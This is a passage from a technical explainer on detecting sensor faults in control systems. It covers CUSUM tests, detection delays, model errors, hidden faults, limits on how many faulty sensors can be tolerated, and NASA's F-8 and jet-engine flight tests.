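| 8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.5: alarm |

No single residual here would have crossed even the 1 percent threshold of 2.3σ. But with h = 4, a healthy sensor would trigger a false alarm about every seven seconds at 50 Hz, so a real monitor needs a higher h.

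*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistics behind these tests, says the desire for speed leads to "trigger-happy" detectors, while too much caution causes long delays. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows both effects in one simulated run, where the mean shifted by 0.1σ at sample 500. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 samples after the shift. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay was lucky, since the average delay for a shift this small is more than 200 samples with a threshold of 2.

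### How long a small bias takes

After a fault, W rises by δ²/2 per sample on average. Let M be the mean number of samples between false alarms. A threshold of ln M is high enough to guarantee M, so the average delay is approximately

ln M / (δ²/2) samples.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to the output of language models, interprets the detection delay as the time needed to collect enough evidence for an alarm. Each sample supplies some evidence, and the limit on false alarms determines how much the detector needs. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, as false alarms become very rare, no test can have a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM.

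At 50 Hz with one false alarm an hour, M is 180,000 and ln M is 12.1. Detecting a 1σ bias therefore takes about 12.1/0.5 = 24 samples, or 0.5 seconds. Detecting a 0.1σ bias takes about 12.1/0.005 = 2,420 samples, or 48 seconds. The next table compares these delays with those of the single-sample threshold. The last column uses a more accurate approximation and lowers the CUSUM threshold until false alarms actually occur once an hour.

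| Lasting shift in the residual | Single-sample threshold | CUSUM, simple formula | CUSUM, more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.2 s | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |
| 1σ | 58 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.3σ | 16 min | 5.4 s | 3.6 s |
| 0.1σ | 38 min | 48 s | 23 s |

The simple formula gives twice the actual delay for the smallest bias, but it shows how the delay depends on the false alarm rate and the size of the bias. Making false alarms rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of M. Going from one false alarm an hour to one a year lengthens the delay for a 1σ bias from 0.5 to only 0.85 seconds. Small biases take much longer to detect, because halving the bias quadruples the delay.

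The shift in these formulas is the shift in the residual. It may be smaller than the sensor's error, or it may soon fade to zero, as it does with a constant position bias on the robot.

The table also assumes that the designer knew the size of the bias. A CUSUM built for a shift δ adds δ(s − δ/2) per sample on average when the true shift is s. If s is less than half of δ, W tends to fall and the alarm goes off only by chance. If s is larger than δ, the test works but takes longer to detect the bias than one built for s. Designers therefore usually set δ to the smallest bias that would do harm. To catch biases of either sign, the software runs two copies of the test, which roughly doubles the false alarms.

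### When the model is wrong

All of these tests assume that a healthy residual averages zero. A model error can shift that average slightly but persistently, which looks just like a sensor bias. A CUSUM built to detect a 0.1σ bias will eventually raise an alarm if model error shifts the average by more than 0.05σ in the same direction, however high its threshold. Detecting smaller faults therefore requires a more accurate model.

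Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, show how narrow the margin can be. Their CUSUM accumulates the normalised innovation squared and subtracts a fixed offset c at every sample:

W(k) = max(0, W(k−1) + q(k) − c).

With m healthy sensors, q averages m, so the offset c must be larger than m. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, W stayed bounded with c at 1.05m but grew without limit at 0.95m, even without a fault. A larger offset is safer but hides small faults. Murguia and Ruths tested offsets from 1.05m to 2m and calculated a threshold for each. When they aimed for false alarms on 2 percent of samples, the simulated rates were between 1.8 and 2.0 percent.

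The F-8's designers expected their models to be wrong and built an allowance into Wald's test. The window average first detected that a pair of sensors disagreed. The software then compared each of the two with a value calculated from other kinds of sensor, and ran a separate test on each difference. Deckert calls this the modified sequential probability ratio test. With the signs reversed to match the earlier equations, and for a positive bias, its total is

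G(k) = G(k−1) + δ[x(k) − δ/2 − e(k)],

where e(k) is the largest error, in units of σ, that the model and a healthy sensor could plausibly produce at that moment. As long as the real error stays below e(k), a healthy sensor's total falls at least as fast as it would with a perfect model. The test is then no more likely to condemn a good sensor than Wald's original.

The allowance e slows the test. For a bias of size δ, the average gain per sample drops from δ²/2 to δ(δ/2 − e). If e is a quarter of δ, the test takes twice as long. If e is half of δ or more, the total no longer tends to rise, and the test may never reach a decision. Deckert writes that choosing e takes considerable engineering judgement, because a low value makes the test unreliable and a high one makes it too slow.

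Several other rules limited the damage from a wrong or slow decision:

- A sensor became "conditionally failed" as soon as its total rose above zero, so the controller could stop using it before the total reached the final limit of 9.2.
- The software never condemned one sensor merely because the other looked healthy.
- A further sequential test monitored the difference between the two readings and cancelled the investigation if they agreed again.
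- Each investigation had a time limit, which was 8 seconds for a rate gyro and 60 seconds for the forward accelerometer. After that, the software withdrew the suspicion and went back to monitoring the pair.

The Mach meters, altimeters and attitude sensors needed a different version of the test because the software could not determine when in the window the fault had begun. This version reset the total to zero whenever the evidence pointed to a healthy sensor, as a CUSUM does, and raised the final limit to 11.4.

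### Adaptive thresholds

Model errors are usually larger when a machine is manoeuvring than when it is still. A fixed threshold must allow for the worst manoeuvre and is therefore too loose the rest of the time. An adaptive threshold changes with the operating conditions, typically as

threshold(k) = cσ + E(k),

where c sets the false-alarm rate from noise alone and E(k) is the largest plausible model error at sample k.

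In the example of the robot on a line, r₂ is the residual that compares changes in speed with the commands. Noise gives the sum of ten successive values of r₂ a standard deviation of 0.07 m/s. If unmodelled friction removes up to 2 percent of the speed at each sample, it can add an error of up to 0.2 m/s to this sum at a speed of 1 m/s. With c = 3, the threshold is 0.21 m/s when the robot stands still, 0.41 m/s at a speed of 1 m/s and 0.61 m/s at 2 m/s. A fixed threshold would have to be 0.61 m/s at every speed. The software should not take the speed for this calculation from the sensor under test, because a sensor that reads too high would raise its own threshold.

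The allowance e(k) in the F-8's test works in the same way. For a rate gyro, it included a scale-factor error of 5 percent and a misalignment of 0.02 radians, both of which cause larger errors the faster the aircraft rotates. The smallest bias of interest in pitch rate was 0.035 rad/s. At a steady pitch rate of 0.35 rad/s, or 20 degrees per second, the 5 percent term alone equals half of that bias, so the test stops accumulating evidence. Deckert suggests that a pilot who learns that an investigation has timed out could fly differently to give the next one a better chance.

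Other allowances depended on flight conditions. Near the speed of sound, where Mach meters are unreliable, the software raised the allowance for their initial error from 1.5 to 30.5 m/s. It also estimated turbulence by filtering and squaring a residual from the sideways motion. When the estimate rose above 0.743 m²/s², the software multiplied the assumed noise variance by 3.6 in its tests of the forward and vertical accelerometers and doubled the allowance for wind shear. It restored the calm settings only when the estimate fell below 0.464 m²/s², which kept it from switching back and forth.

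### Two sensors and a detector

The right balance between false alarms and missed detections depends on how much each harms the whole system. In *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, Hu and Seiler calculate this for a machine with a primary sensor, a backup and a detector that monitors the primary. At the first alarm, the software switches permanently to the backup. The system fails if it uses bad data for too many samples in a row.

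Let q now be the probability that a given sensor fails within an hour, D the probability that the detector catches a failure of the primary in time, and F the probability of a false alarm within an hour. When q and F are small, the probability that the system fails within an hour is approximately

q(1 − D) + Dq² + Fq(1 − q).

In the first term, the primary fails and the detector misses it. In the second, the detector catches the failure, but the backup fails too. In the third, a false alarm discards a good primary and the backup then fails.

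With q = 0.001, voting among three sensors fails about 3 times in a million hours. The second term accounts for about 1 in a million, leaving 2 in a million for the others, so missed detections and false alarms, (1 − D) + F, can total at most about 0.002. Even a detector that never missed a fault could raise only one false alarm every 500 hours. The two errors count equally because each leaves the machine dependent on a single sensor.

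Hu and Seiler's example uses this failure rate, 100 samples a second and a limit of 20 bad samples in a row, or 0.2 seconds. The detector compares each residual with a fixed threshold. Its performance depends mainly on the size of the fault relative to the noise:

| Shift caused by the fault | Probability of system failure per hour |
|---|---|
| 10σ | Near 1 in a million with a suitable threshold, better than triple voting |
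| 6σ | Somewhat higher, and only a narrow range of thresholds comes close to 1 in a million |
| 2σ or less | About 1 in 1,000 even with the best threshold, the same as one sensor |
| 1σ, with a badly chosen threshold | Above 1 in 1,000, worse than one sensor |

In the last row, a false alarm within the hour is more likely than the detection of a real fault. Hu and Seiler recommend likelihood-ratio tests for small faults. To match triple voting under the same conditions, the single-sample threshold needs a shift of about 5.4σ, while CUSUM, a likelihood-ratio test, would need a little over 2σ according to the CUSUM formulas.

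The calculation leaves out several things that would make a real system worse. It assumes that the two sensors fail independently and that the sensors behind the residual never fail. It also treats the detector's decisions as independent from one sample to the next, but a lasting model error would correlate them. Even a perfect detector leaves the q² term, which is 1 in a million, while commercial flight controls must typically have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

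## Which sensor faults stay hidden?

A better statistical test raises an alarm sooner, but only while the fault keeps shifting the residual. Some sensor faults shift the residual only briefly, even though the sensor stays wrong, and others never shift it. Designers can work out in advance which faults will behave this way, because this depends mostly on the plant, the choice of sensors and the commands.

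### Detectable, strongly detectable and isolable faults

The calculation uses the transfer from fault to residual, which is the rule that turns a sensor's error over time into the residual over time. Let z stand for a shift of one sample, so that z f(k) means f(k+1). For the robot on a line, the two parity residuals then become

r₁ = (z − 1) f_p − 0.1 f_v

r₂ = (z − 1) f_v.

Chen calls a fault detectable in a residual if the transfer between them is not zero. The factor z − 1 meets that condition, so a position fault is detectable in r₁. A fault is strongly detectable if the steady-state gain, the transfer's value for a constant error, is also nonzero. Shifting a constant error by one sample leaves it unchanged, so z = 1. The gain from f_p to r₁ is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, while the gain from f_v to r₁ is −0.1. This makes a speed bias strongly detectable in r₁, but not a position bias.

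Varga extends strong detectability to errors that oscillate. For a sine wave of frequency ω radians per sample, the factor z − 1 has a magnitude of 2 sin(ω/2), so r₁ responds less to slower oscillations. If the robot's position error swings half a metre either way every ten seconds, ω is 0.063 and r₁ swings only 3 cm either way.

Unknown disturbances can hide a fault completely. For a fault to be detectable, Varga requires that adding its column to the matrix of transfers from disturbances to readings raise the matrix's rank, which means that no combination of disturbances can imitate the fault. According to *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019), this generally holds when there are more measurements than disturbances. The robot has two sensors, so it can cope with one unknown disturbance, such as a slope. If the floor is also a conveyor belt of unknown and varying speed, any value of r₁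 could come from the belt and any value of r₂ from the slope, so faults in either sensor are undetectable.

Isolability depends on the whole set of possible faults. Varga calls a table of zeros and ones weakly isolating if every fault has a different column, which is enough when faults occur one at a time. A strongly isolating table can separate any number of simultaneous faults. To check whether a residual can ignore one fault and respond to another, the designer treats the first as a disturbance and repeats the rank test.

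Chen shows that if only sensors can fail, a residual can respond to any chosen group of them and ignore the rest. For example, if the robot's motor is reliable, r₂ responds only to the speed sensor and r₃ only to the position sensor. But the transfer function from the position sensor's fault f_p to r₃ is (z − 1)², so a constant bias or a steady drift appears in r₃ for only a sample or two. A fault can therefore be isolable and still be very easy to miss.

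### Why a position bias vanishes

Chen proved that no observer gain keeps a cart-position bias visible in the pendulum example. The proof relies on a column of zeros in the model, which is there because no force depends on the cart's absolute position.

A more general argument covers every method, not just observers. Suppose some constant vector x₀ satisfies A x₀ = x₀. Then

A(x + x₀) + B u = (A x + B u) + x₀,

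so if x(k) obeys the model, x(k) + x₀ obeys it too, under the same commands. A plant at x + x₀ with healthy sensors gives exactly the same readings as a plant at x whose sensors have the constant error C x₀. For the robot, x₀ can be half a metre of position and no speed, so no method can find a half-metre position bias from readings taken after the onset.

The same problem affects other quantities that change only by accumulation, such as a heading, which accumulates from the rate of turn. It does not affect the pendulum's angle, because a pendulum that really leaned by two degrees would start to fall. A constant error in the angle sensor is therefore inconsistent with the other readings for as long as it lasts, and it stayed visible in Chen's simulation.

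The fault still affects the plant after its effect on the residual disappears. For example, a robot with a position bias keeps stopping in the wrong place. Chen therefore rejects some engineers' explanation that the residual vanishes because the fault stops affecting the plant. Chen instead blames the design of the residual generator, which is only partly right. A generator with a longer memory retains the jump at onset for longer, but later readings add no information about the bias. To find the bias from those readings, the robot needs another measurement that depends on absolute position, such as the distance to a known wall.

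### How a Kalman filter absorbs a drift

A drift keeps growing, so it might seem certain to show eventually. The following filter shows why it may not. It tracks a single quantity x that wanders at random:

x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k)

y(k) = x(k) + n(k).

The estimate follows x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + K γ(k), where γ(k) = y(k) − x̂(k) is the innovation. The best gain K is 0.1 if the standard deviation of the sensor noise is about 9.5 times that of the random steps. Let ρ(n) be the fault's contribution to the innovation n samples after onset.

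A bias b appears in full at first, so ρ(0) = b. Each correction then moves the estimate a fraction K of the way towards the faulty reading, which gives

ρ(n) = b(1 − K)ⁿ.

With K = 0.1, the contribution falls to 35 percent of the bias after 10 samples and to 10 percent after 22.

With a drift of d per sample, the reading moves away by d at each sample while the correction closes a fraction K of the gap:

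ρ(n+1) = (1 − K) ρ(n) + d.

The two effects balance when ρ = d/K. From then on, the estimate stays d/K behind the drifting sensor, so the innovation stops growing while the error in the estimate keeps growing. The next table uses K = 0.1 and d = 0.01σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the innovation when the sensor is healthy.

| Samples since onset | Sensor error | Shift in the innovation | Error in the estimate |
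|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10σ | 0.065σ | 0.035σ |
| 50 | 0.50σ | 0.099σ | 0.40σ |
| 100 | 1.00σ | 0.100σ | 0.90σ |
| 1,000 | 10.0σ | 0.100σ | 9.90σ |

The estimate moves another σ away from the truth every 100 samples, while the innovation stays at 0.1σ. A chi-squared test on single samples, set to flag 1 percent of healthy readings, would flag 1.04 percent of the faulty ones. A CUSUM built for a shift of 0.1σ does much better, but its delay is 23 seconds, or 1,150 samples at 50 Hz. By the time the alarm comes, the estimate is wrong by about 11σ and the machine may already be damaged.

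This calculation assumes a perfect model. If the monitor must tolerate a lasting shift of ε because the model may be wrong, it can miss any drift slower than Kε per sample, however long the drift lasts. A small K makes drifts easier to detect but makes the estimate slower to follow real changes.

*AMZ Driverless* (Kabzan, Valls and colleagues, 2019) describes an autonomous electric racing car from ETH Zurich that had this problem. An extended Kalman filter estimated the car's velocity from several kinds of sensor, including wheel-speed sensors, an optical ground-speed sensor and satellite navigation. The team checked the readings with a chi-squared test, which worked "flawlessly" for outliers but detected drift only after a long time, when the error was already large. This fits the example, because a spike reaches the innovation at full size before the filter can adjust, whereas a drift gives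 the filter time to follow.

To address this, the team compared the sensors with one another. For each quantity, the software adds up the squared distances of the readings from their mean. If the total exceeds a limit, it removes the sensor that contributes most. Suppose three sensors give speeds of 10.0, 10.1 and 10.9 m/s. Their mean is 10.33 and the total is 0.49, of which the third sensor contributes 0.32. Removing that sensor reduces the total to 0.005. Kabzan and colleagues note that the check needs more than two sensors to work well. Two readings are always equally far from their mean, so the check can't tell which sensor is faulty. The check finds drift because it doesn't use the filter's estimate, but it is a form of voting and can fail if several sensors drift together.

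Another remedy is to process the innovation further. In Zhou and Zhu's simulations of drift faults, a low-pass filter, which smooths out rapid variations, raised the share of faulty samples that the Kalman innovation flagged from 1.5 to 70 percent. On average, the first alarm still came about 1,160 samples after the drift began.

A designer can also stop the suspect sensor from correcting the estimate at all. *Improved sensor fault detection isolation and mitigation using multiple observers approach* (2017) detects faults in critical sensors using models that run without this correction, called open-loop observers. The paper simulates a vehicle suspension, which suits open-loop observers because it settles by itself after a bump.

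### Stuck sensors on a quiet machine

How soon a stuck sensor shows depends on how fast the machine moves away from the stuck value.

Suppose the robot's position sensor sticks while the robot moves slowly, and the software adds up successive values of r₁. The table gives the time until the distance missing from the position readings exceeds three standard deviations of the sum, assuming the same sensor noise as before.

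| Speed | Missing distance per sample | Time to exceed three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 1 cm | 0.6 s |
| 0.01 m/s | 1 mm | 23 s |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

A robot holding its position may give no evidence of a sensor fault for hours, and then need that sensor as soon as it moves.

A long run of identical values also suggests that a sensor is stuck, because a healthy sensor's readings vary slightly even when the robot stands still. This check works only if the sensor reports in steps smaller than its noise. A healthy position sensor that rounds to the nearest 10 cm can repeat the same value for an hour.

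### Feedback that makes the reading look right

A controller can hide a sensor fault by driving the faulty reading to its target. Many controllers use integral action, which keeps changing the command for as long as the output differs from its target. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that this drives a persistent deviation to zero if the loop is stable and the actuator is powerful enough. But the controller can only act on the measured deviation. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) makes this point about an electrolyzer, which splits water with an electric current. If the current sensor is faulty, the controller brings the measured current to the target while the true current stays off target.

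The trade magazine PharmTech (2006) gives an example from drug testing. A storage chamber must stay at 50 percent relative humidity, and its sensor sends 1 volt for every 10 percent. An alarm sounds if the signal leaves the range from 4.5 to 5.5 volts. Suppose the sensor drifts until it sends 5 volts when the true humidity is 48 percent. The controller holds the signal at 5 volts, so the display shows 50 percent and the alarm stays silent. If the drift continues, the chamber can leave its permitted range with no change on the display.

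An alarm that checks only the controlled reading cannot find this fault. A model-based residual sometimes can, because it also uses the commands. Holding a chamber at 48 percent humidity usually takes slightly less added moisture than holding it at 50 percent, so an accurate model could reveal the fault. But the robot's command to stand still is zero at both 9.5 and 10 metres, so feedback hides a position bias from both checks.

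Feedback can also make a healthy sensor look faulty. In the chamber, the reading from a healthy second humidity sensor not used for control would fall to 48 percent, while the faulty one would stay at its usual 50. A program that looks for unusual readings would flag the healthy sensor. Methods that use correlations learned from normal operation have the same weakness, because the controller's response to one bad reading changes every quantity it influences.

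### Deliberate test inputs

If a fault doesn't show while a machine is barely moving, the controller can deliberately move the machine to reveal it. Engineers call this active fault diagnosis. Tapping a car's brakes to find out whether they work is a familiar example.

Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, show why watching may not be enough. They consider a machine with two commands and a possible fault that halves the effect of the second. If the second command stays at zero, the healthy and faulty models predict the same readings, whatever the first command does. More data or a better filter won't help. Their measure of diagnosability takes the true model and each wrong one, and averages

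(ŷ_true − ŷ_wrong)ᵀ S⁻¹ (ŷ_true − ŷ_wrong)

over a window, where the two ŷ are the predicted readings and S is the covariance of the wrong model's innovation. The measure is the smallest of these averages. If it is zero, at least one wrong explanation fits as well as the true one. Kong and colleagues choose commands that make the predictions differ more. In simulations of two water tanks and a Mars satellite, this made wrong diagnoses much rarer and shortened the delay compared with passive monitoring. Their faults were in the plant, but the same reasoning applies to sensors.

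For example, a robot that is standing still can check for a stuck position sensor by making a short move. It accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, then brakes at the same rate for another 0.4 seconds. According to the model, it moves 8 cm. The sum of r₁ over the move is −8 cm if the position sensor is stuck and +8 cm if the speed sensor is stuck at zero. Noise gives this sum a standard deviation of about 2 cm, so the test can detect either fault and tell the two apart.

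The same move barely reveals a 10 percent scale-factor error in the speed sensor, because the error changes the sum by only 8 mm. A position bias doesn't show up at all, since a reading that is half a metre too high before the move is still that much too high afterwards. The argument with x₀ holds for any sequence of commands, so no test input can reveal such a bias.

Test inputs also interfere with the machine's work. In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024), a simulated system under feedback control could not be diagnosed reliably without an extra input. With an input of limited energy, the software found the correct model after 400 time steps, while the outputs still roughly followed their targets. That may be quick enough for a slow process, but at ten samples a second it would take 40 seconds. The controller in *Active Fault Identification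 and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) trades off following the target against identifying the fault quickly. According to that paper, earlier methods for designing test inputs under uncertainty did not guarantee safety during closed-loop operation. Safety matters here because the machine makes the test movement when one of its sensors may be faulty. The robot needs at least 8 cm of free space ahead, plus an allowance for not knowing exactly where it is.

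A larger movement makes a fault harder to detect if it raises the threshold by more than it increases the fault's effect. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) points out that a larger command can increase the uncertainty in the model, and with it the threshold. Suppose the robot accelerates from rest to 1 m/s in one second with a 10 percent scale-factor error in its speed sensor. The error changes the sum of r₂ by 0.1 m/s, but the allowance for unmodelled friction raises the adaptive threshold by 0.2 m/s.

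### How many sensors can be faulty at once?

Security researchers have proved a limit on how many wrong sensors software can tolerate. They assume an attacker controls some of the sensors, but the result also covers faults because it allows errors of any size and shape. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) consider a noise-free linear plant where up to s sensors may be wrong and nobody knows which. They prove that software can recover the state if and only if the plant stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings still determine the state over time.

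The number is 2s because two states can fit the same readings, each with a different set of s sensors assumed faulty. Together the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are healthy in both cases, so their readings must fit both states. If the remaining sensors determine the state, the two states must be the same. Conversely, if removing some 2s sensors leaves two different states that give the same readings, an attacker can split the removed sensors into halves and corrupt one half so that the readings could equally be explained by faults in the other.

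Detecting a fault requires less redundancy than identifying which sensors are faulty. A set of errors escapes detection only if the readings match those of a healthy plant in a different state. Detecting any errors in up to s sensors therefore requires the plant to stay observable after any s sensors are removed.

The robot can work out its speed from successive positions, but it can't work out its position from speed alone. So at least one position sensor must remain after each removal.

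| Position sensors | Speed sensors | Faults it can always detect | Faults it can always tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

As the first row shows, the position bias also stays hidden because the robot's other sensors can't determine where it is. Extra speed sensors don't change this. They can help isolate a drifting position sensor, as in the bank of observers, but the robot then has no other position reading to use.

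No arrangement can tolerate faults in half or more of the sensors, because removing twice that number leaves none. Voting among duplicate sensors has the same limit, since three sensors tolerate one fault and five tolerate two. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) notes that checking the condition on a large machine is laborious because it involves every possible choice of sensors to remove. With 20 sensors and up to five faults, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten to remove.

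Faulty actuators make the condition stricter. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) shows that with up to r faulty actuators and s faulty sensors, the state must remain recoverable after removing any 2s sensors, even if any 2r actuator inputs are unknown. In some systems, half or more of the actuators can be faulty. The robot has only one motor, but with three position sensors it could tolerate a fault in that motor and in one of the sensors, since positions over time reveal the speed even when the command is unknown.

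Real faults are often easier to handle than the worst case the theorem covers. They usually begin one at a time after a healthy period, and once the software has removed a faulty sensor, it no longer has to identify that sensor. Four duplicate sensors can therefore tolerate two faults in succession but not two at once. Kabzan and colleagues also analysed their car for the case in which the failed sensors have already been identified. The velocity filter could lose either the ground-speed sensor or satellite navigation and still determine its full state. If the inertial unit failed as well, the rate of turn became unobservable. The team then added the assumption that the wheels were not slipping, which is reliable only below about 6 m/s.

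When measurements are noisy, exact recovery is no longer guaranteed, and errors near the noise level can stay hidden even when the theorem's condition is met. The limit is also on the number of faulty sensors, not the number of causes, so a single common-mode fault can affect enough sensors to exceed it, as happened on the A320 near Perpignan.

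## How well have these methods worked on real machines?

Between September 1979 and July 1981, NASA tested many of these methods in flight on the F-8, aiming to manage with fewer sensors. In *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification for the NASA F-8 DFBW*, Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978) argued that the third sensor in a voting set must be bought and maintained but does little except vote. Their design used only two sensors of each type. A disagreement within a pair revealed a fault, and physical relations with the readings of other kinds of sensor then showed which of the two was wrong.

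The pair handled detection, so the physical relations only had to be accurate for the few seconds that isolation took. Small model errors had little time to build up.

### The F-8 flight tests

Deckert describes three relations that did most of the work:

- The rate gyros and attitude sensors checked each other, because the rate of turn added up over time must equal the change in attitude.
- For the forward and vertical accelerometers and the Mach meters, the software compared accumulated acceleration with the change in airspeed.
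- For the lateral accelerometers and the angle-of-attack vanes, it used an aerodynamic model, which predicts the forces on the aircraft from its speed and its angle to the air.

A fourth relation, between altitude and vertical acceleration, was of little use. Its errors were unexpectedly large in the first flights. NASA staff then told the team that earlier attempts to model these altimeters had suggested that the readings lagged by about half a second and stuck until the altitude had changed by between 10 and 30 metres. The team had to allow for so much error that a simple check for sudden jumps worked just as well. They also had to replace the attitude gyros, which became inaccurate at steep bank angles.

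The new software ran alongside the F-8's existing voting system, which stayed in control, so a wrong decision could not endanger the pilot. The pilot used a cockpit panel to add simulated faults to one sensor of a pair. The table gives average isolation times in nearly steady flight at Mach 0.6 and 6,100 metres.

| Sensor | Bias | Time to isolate | Drift | Time to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral accelerometer | 0.3 g | 0.3 s | 0.2 g per second | 1.38 s |
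| Roll-rate gyro | 7.5°/s | 0.48 s | 5°/s per second | 1.44 s |
| Angle-of-attack vane | 3° | 0.54 s | 2° per second | 2.1 s |
| Pitch-rate gyro | 3°/s | 0.9 s | 2°/s per second | 1.8 s |
| Vertical accelerometer | 0.3 g | 6.51 s | 0.2 g per second | 3.84 s |
| Forward accelerometer | 0.3 g | 7.26 s | 0.2 g per second | 3.6 s |

The lateral accelerometer was quick to check because the aerodynamic model predicts acceleration directly. The forward accelerometer took much longer because its error had to accumulate into a noticeable difference in speed. Changes in wind also alter airspeed, so the software had to wait until the difference was too large to be caused by wind. Deckert suggests reducing this allowance for wind in calm air, which would shorten the delay. Until the software isolated the fault, a controller would have used the average of the two readings, which contained half the error.

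The drifts in these tests were very fast, such as 2 degrees per second for an angle-of-attack vane, so the times in the table don't apply to slow drifts. A slow drift in one vane would still have made the two vanes' readings differ eventually. But for the Mach meters, altimeters and attitude sensors, the software checked only for changes within the last three to six samples, or 0.36 seconds at most. A slow drift in one of these would probably have gone undetected, and Deckert reports no drift tests for them.

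Manoeuvres could help or hinder isolation. When one pitch-rate gyro gave only half the true rate, the software detected a fault as the aircraft pitched down, but the manoeuvre ended before it could identify the faulty gyro. It then reset and isolated the fault about a second into the next manoeuvre. In a 3 g turn, however, a vertical-accelerometer bias took 268 samples, or 16 seconds, to isolate. This test used the pitch rate, and one of the pitch-rate gyros read about 5 percent low.

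Two real failures also occurred. In one, the electrical sensor on an angle-of-attack vane developed a break at Mach 1.05. The new software identified the faulty vane 24 seconds before the existing software detected that the two vanes disagreed. In the other, one of the three flight computers failed, and every reading it handled jumped to its negative limit. Simple self-tests flagged all these readings at once, and checks against the physical relations confirmed every one as faulty within 1.3 seconds.

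### Wrong models and shared errors

The team also tested the software with a deliberately wrong model. In one test, the aircraft was in a 3.4 g turn, one vane had a bias of 3 degrees, and the model's lift coefficient was 10 percent too low. The model error made the healthy vane look faulty too, in the direction the software was checking. But the resulting error stayed within the allowance for model errors, and the software correctly identified the faulty vane after 0.6 seconds. At high angles of attack, where the lift model was less accurate, the software sometimes could not determine which vane was faulty, but it never rejected the healthy one in tests with this model error.

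In one test that failed repeatedly, the software had difficulty isolating a positive bias in a vertical accelerometer during tight turns to either side. After extensive analysis, Deckert traced the problem to the two Mach meters, which both appeared to read 0.05 too low. They drew air pressure from the same openings, so comparing them did not reveal the error.

In a turn, the expected vertical acceleration depends on airspeed multiplied by pitch rate. At the F-8's altitude, a Mach number error of 0.05 is an airspeed error of about 16 m/s. At a pitch rate of 0.09 rad/s, this causes an error of 1.4 m/s², or 0.15 g, in the expected acceleration, which is half the bias the software was trying to isolate. When Deckert removed the Mach error from the recorded data and reran the software, it isolated the accelerometer faults without trouble.

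As a partial defence against common-mode faults, the 1978 design also ran the physical tests at regular intervals to catch changes that affected both sensors of a pair. But these tests would probably have missed an error that both Mach meters had from the start, since the Mach meter test responded only to changes.

The results are impressive for 1981, but the flights totaled only about nine hours, which Deckert says is too short to measure the rates of false alarms and missed detections. Even nine hours without a false alarm would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about one every three hours. Hu and Seiler's example allowed at most one false alarm every 500 hours. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1,500 hours without a false alarm.

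Deckert concludes that the choice of decision rule mattered much less than the interpretation of slow changes in a residual, which can come from a faulty sensor or a model error. The project's history supports this, since the main software changes after the first seven flights, apart from new parameter values, concerned the altimeters. *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy*, a 1977 design study for the A-7D attack aircraft, had similarly found that detectors based on classical methods performed about as well as those based on Kalman filters, while estimating gusts improved detection. It also found that isolating faults with only one sensor of each type was difficult without a lot of computation.

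### Jet engines with one sensor of each type

NASA's jet-engine programme attempted this harder problem. In *Full-Scale Engine Demonstration of an Advanced Sensor Failure Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation*, Merrill, DeLaat and colleagues (1987) tested their software on a full-size F100 fighter engine in a chamber that reproduces air conditions at high altitude. The software monitored five sensors, which measured two rotor speeds, two pressures and a temperature. It had no duplicate readings to compare, so it used a model of the engine both to detect faults and to isolate them.

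The core was a generalised bank of five Kalman filters, each leaving out a different sensor, plus a sixth that used all five. For each filter, the software added up the squared residuals, scaled by each sensor's expected error. It then subtracted each reduced filter's total from the full filter's. When the largest difference crossed a threshold, the software flagged the sensor left out of the corresponding filter as faulty. A separate check caught hard faults by comparing each residual with a fixed limit.

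The filter bank's adaptive threshold rose while the engine was speeding up or slowing down, so Merrill and colleagues could lower it to 80 percent of its original value for steady running.

To accommodate a fault, the software removed the faulty sensor from every filter and gave the controller an estimate in place of the reading, so the controller did not have to change. The whole system ran on three ordinary microprocessors, which updated the control every 40 milliseconds.

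Merrill and colleagues simulated faults by adding a voltage to the sensor signals. The next table gives the smallest faults the software detected in simulated flight at 10,000 feet and Mach 0.6, with the engine at its highest power without the afterburner. The team chose each drift rate so that detection took about five seconds. The last column is the drift rate multiplied by five seconds.

| Sensor | Hard-fault limit | Smallest sudden bias detected | Slowest drift detected in about 5 s | Error after 5 s of drift |
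|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan speed | 600 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s | 625 rpm |
| Compressor speed | 800 rpm | 350 rpm | 125 rpm/s | 625 rpm |
| Burner pressure | 60 psi | 14 psi | 2.5 psi/s | 12.5 psi |
| Nozzle pressure | 10 psi | 3 psi | 0.6 psi/s | 3 psi |
| Turbine inlet temperature | 500 °F | 200 °F | 100 °F/s | 500 °F |

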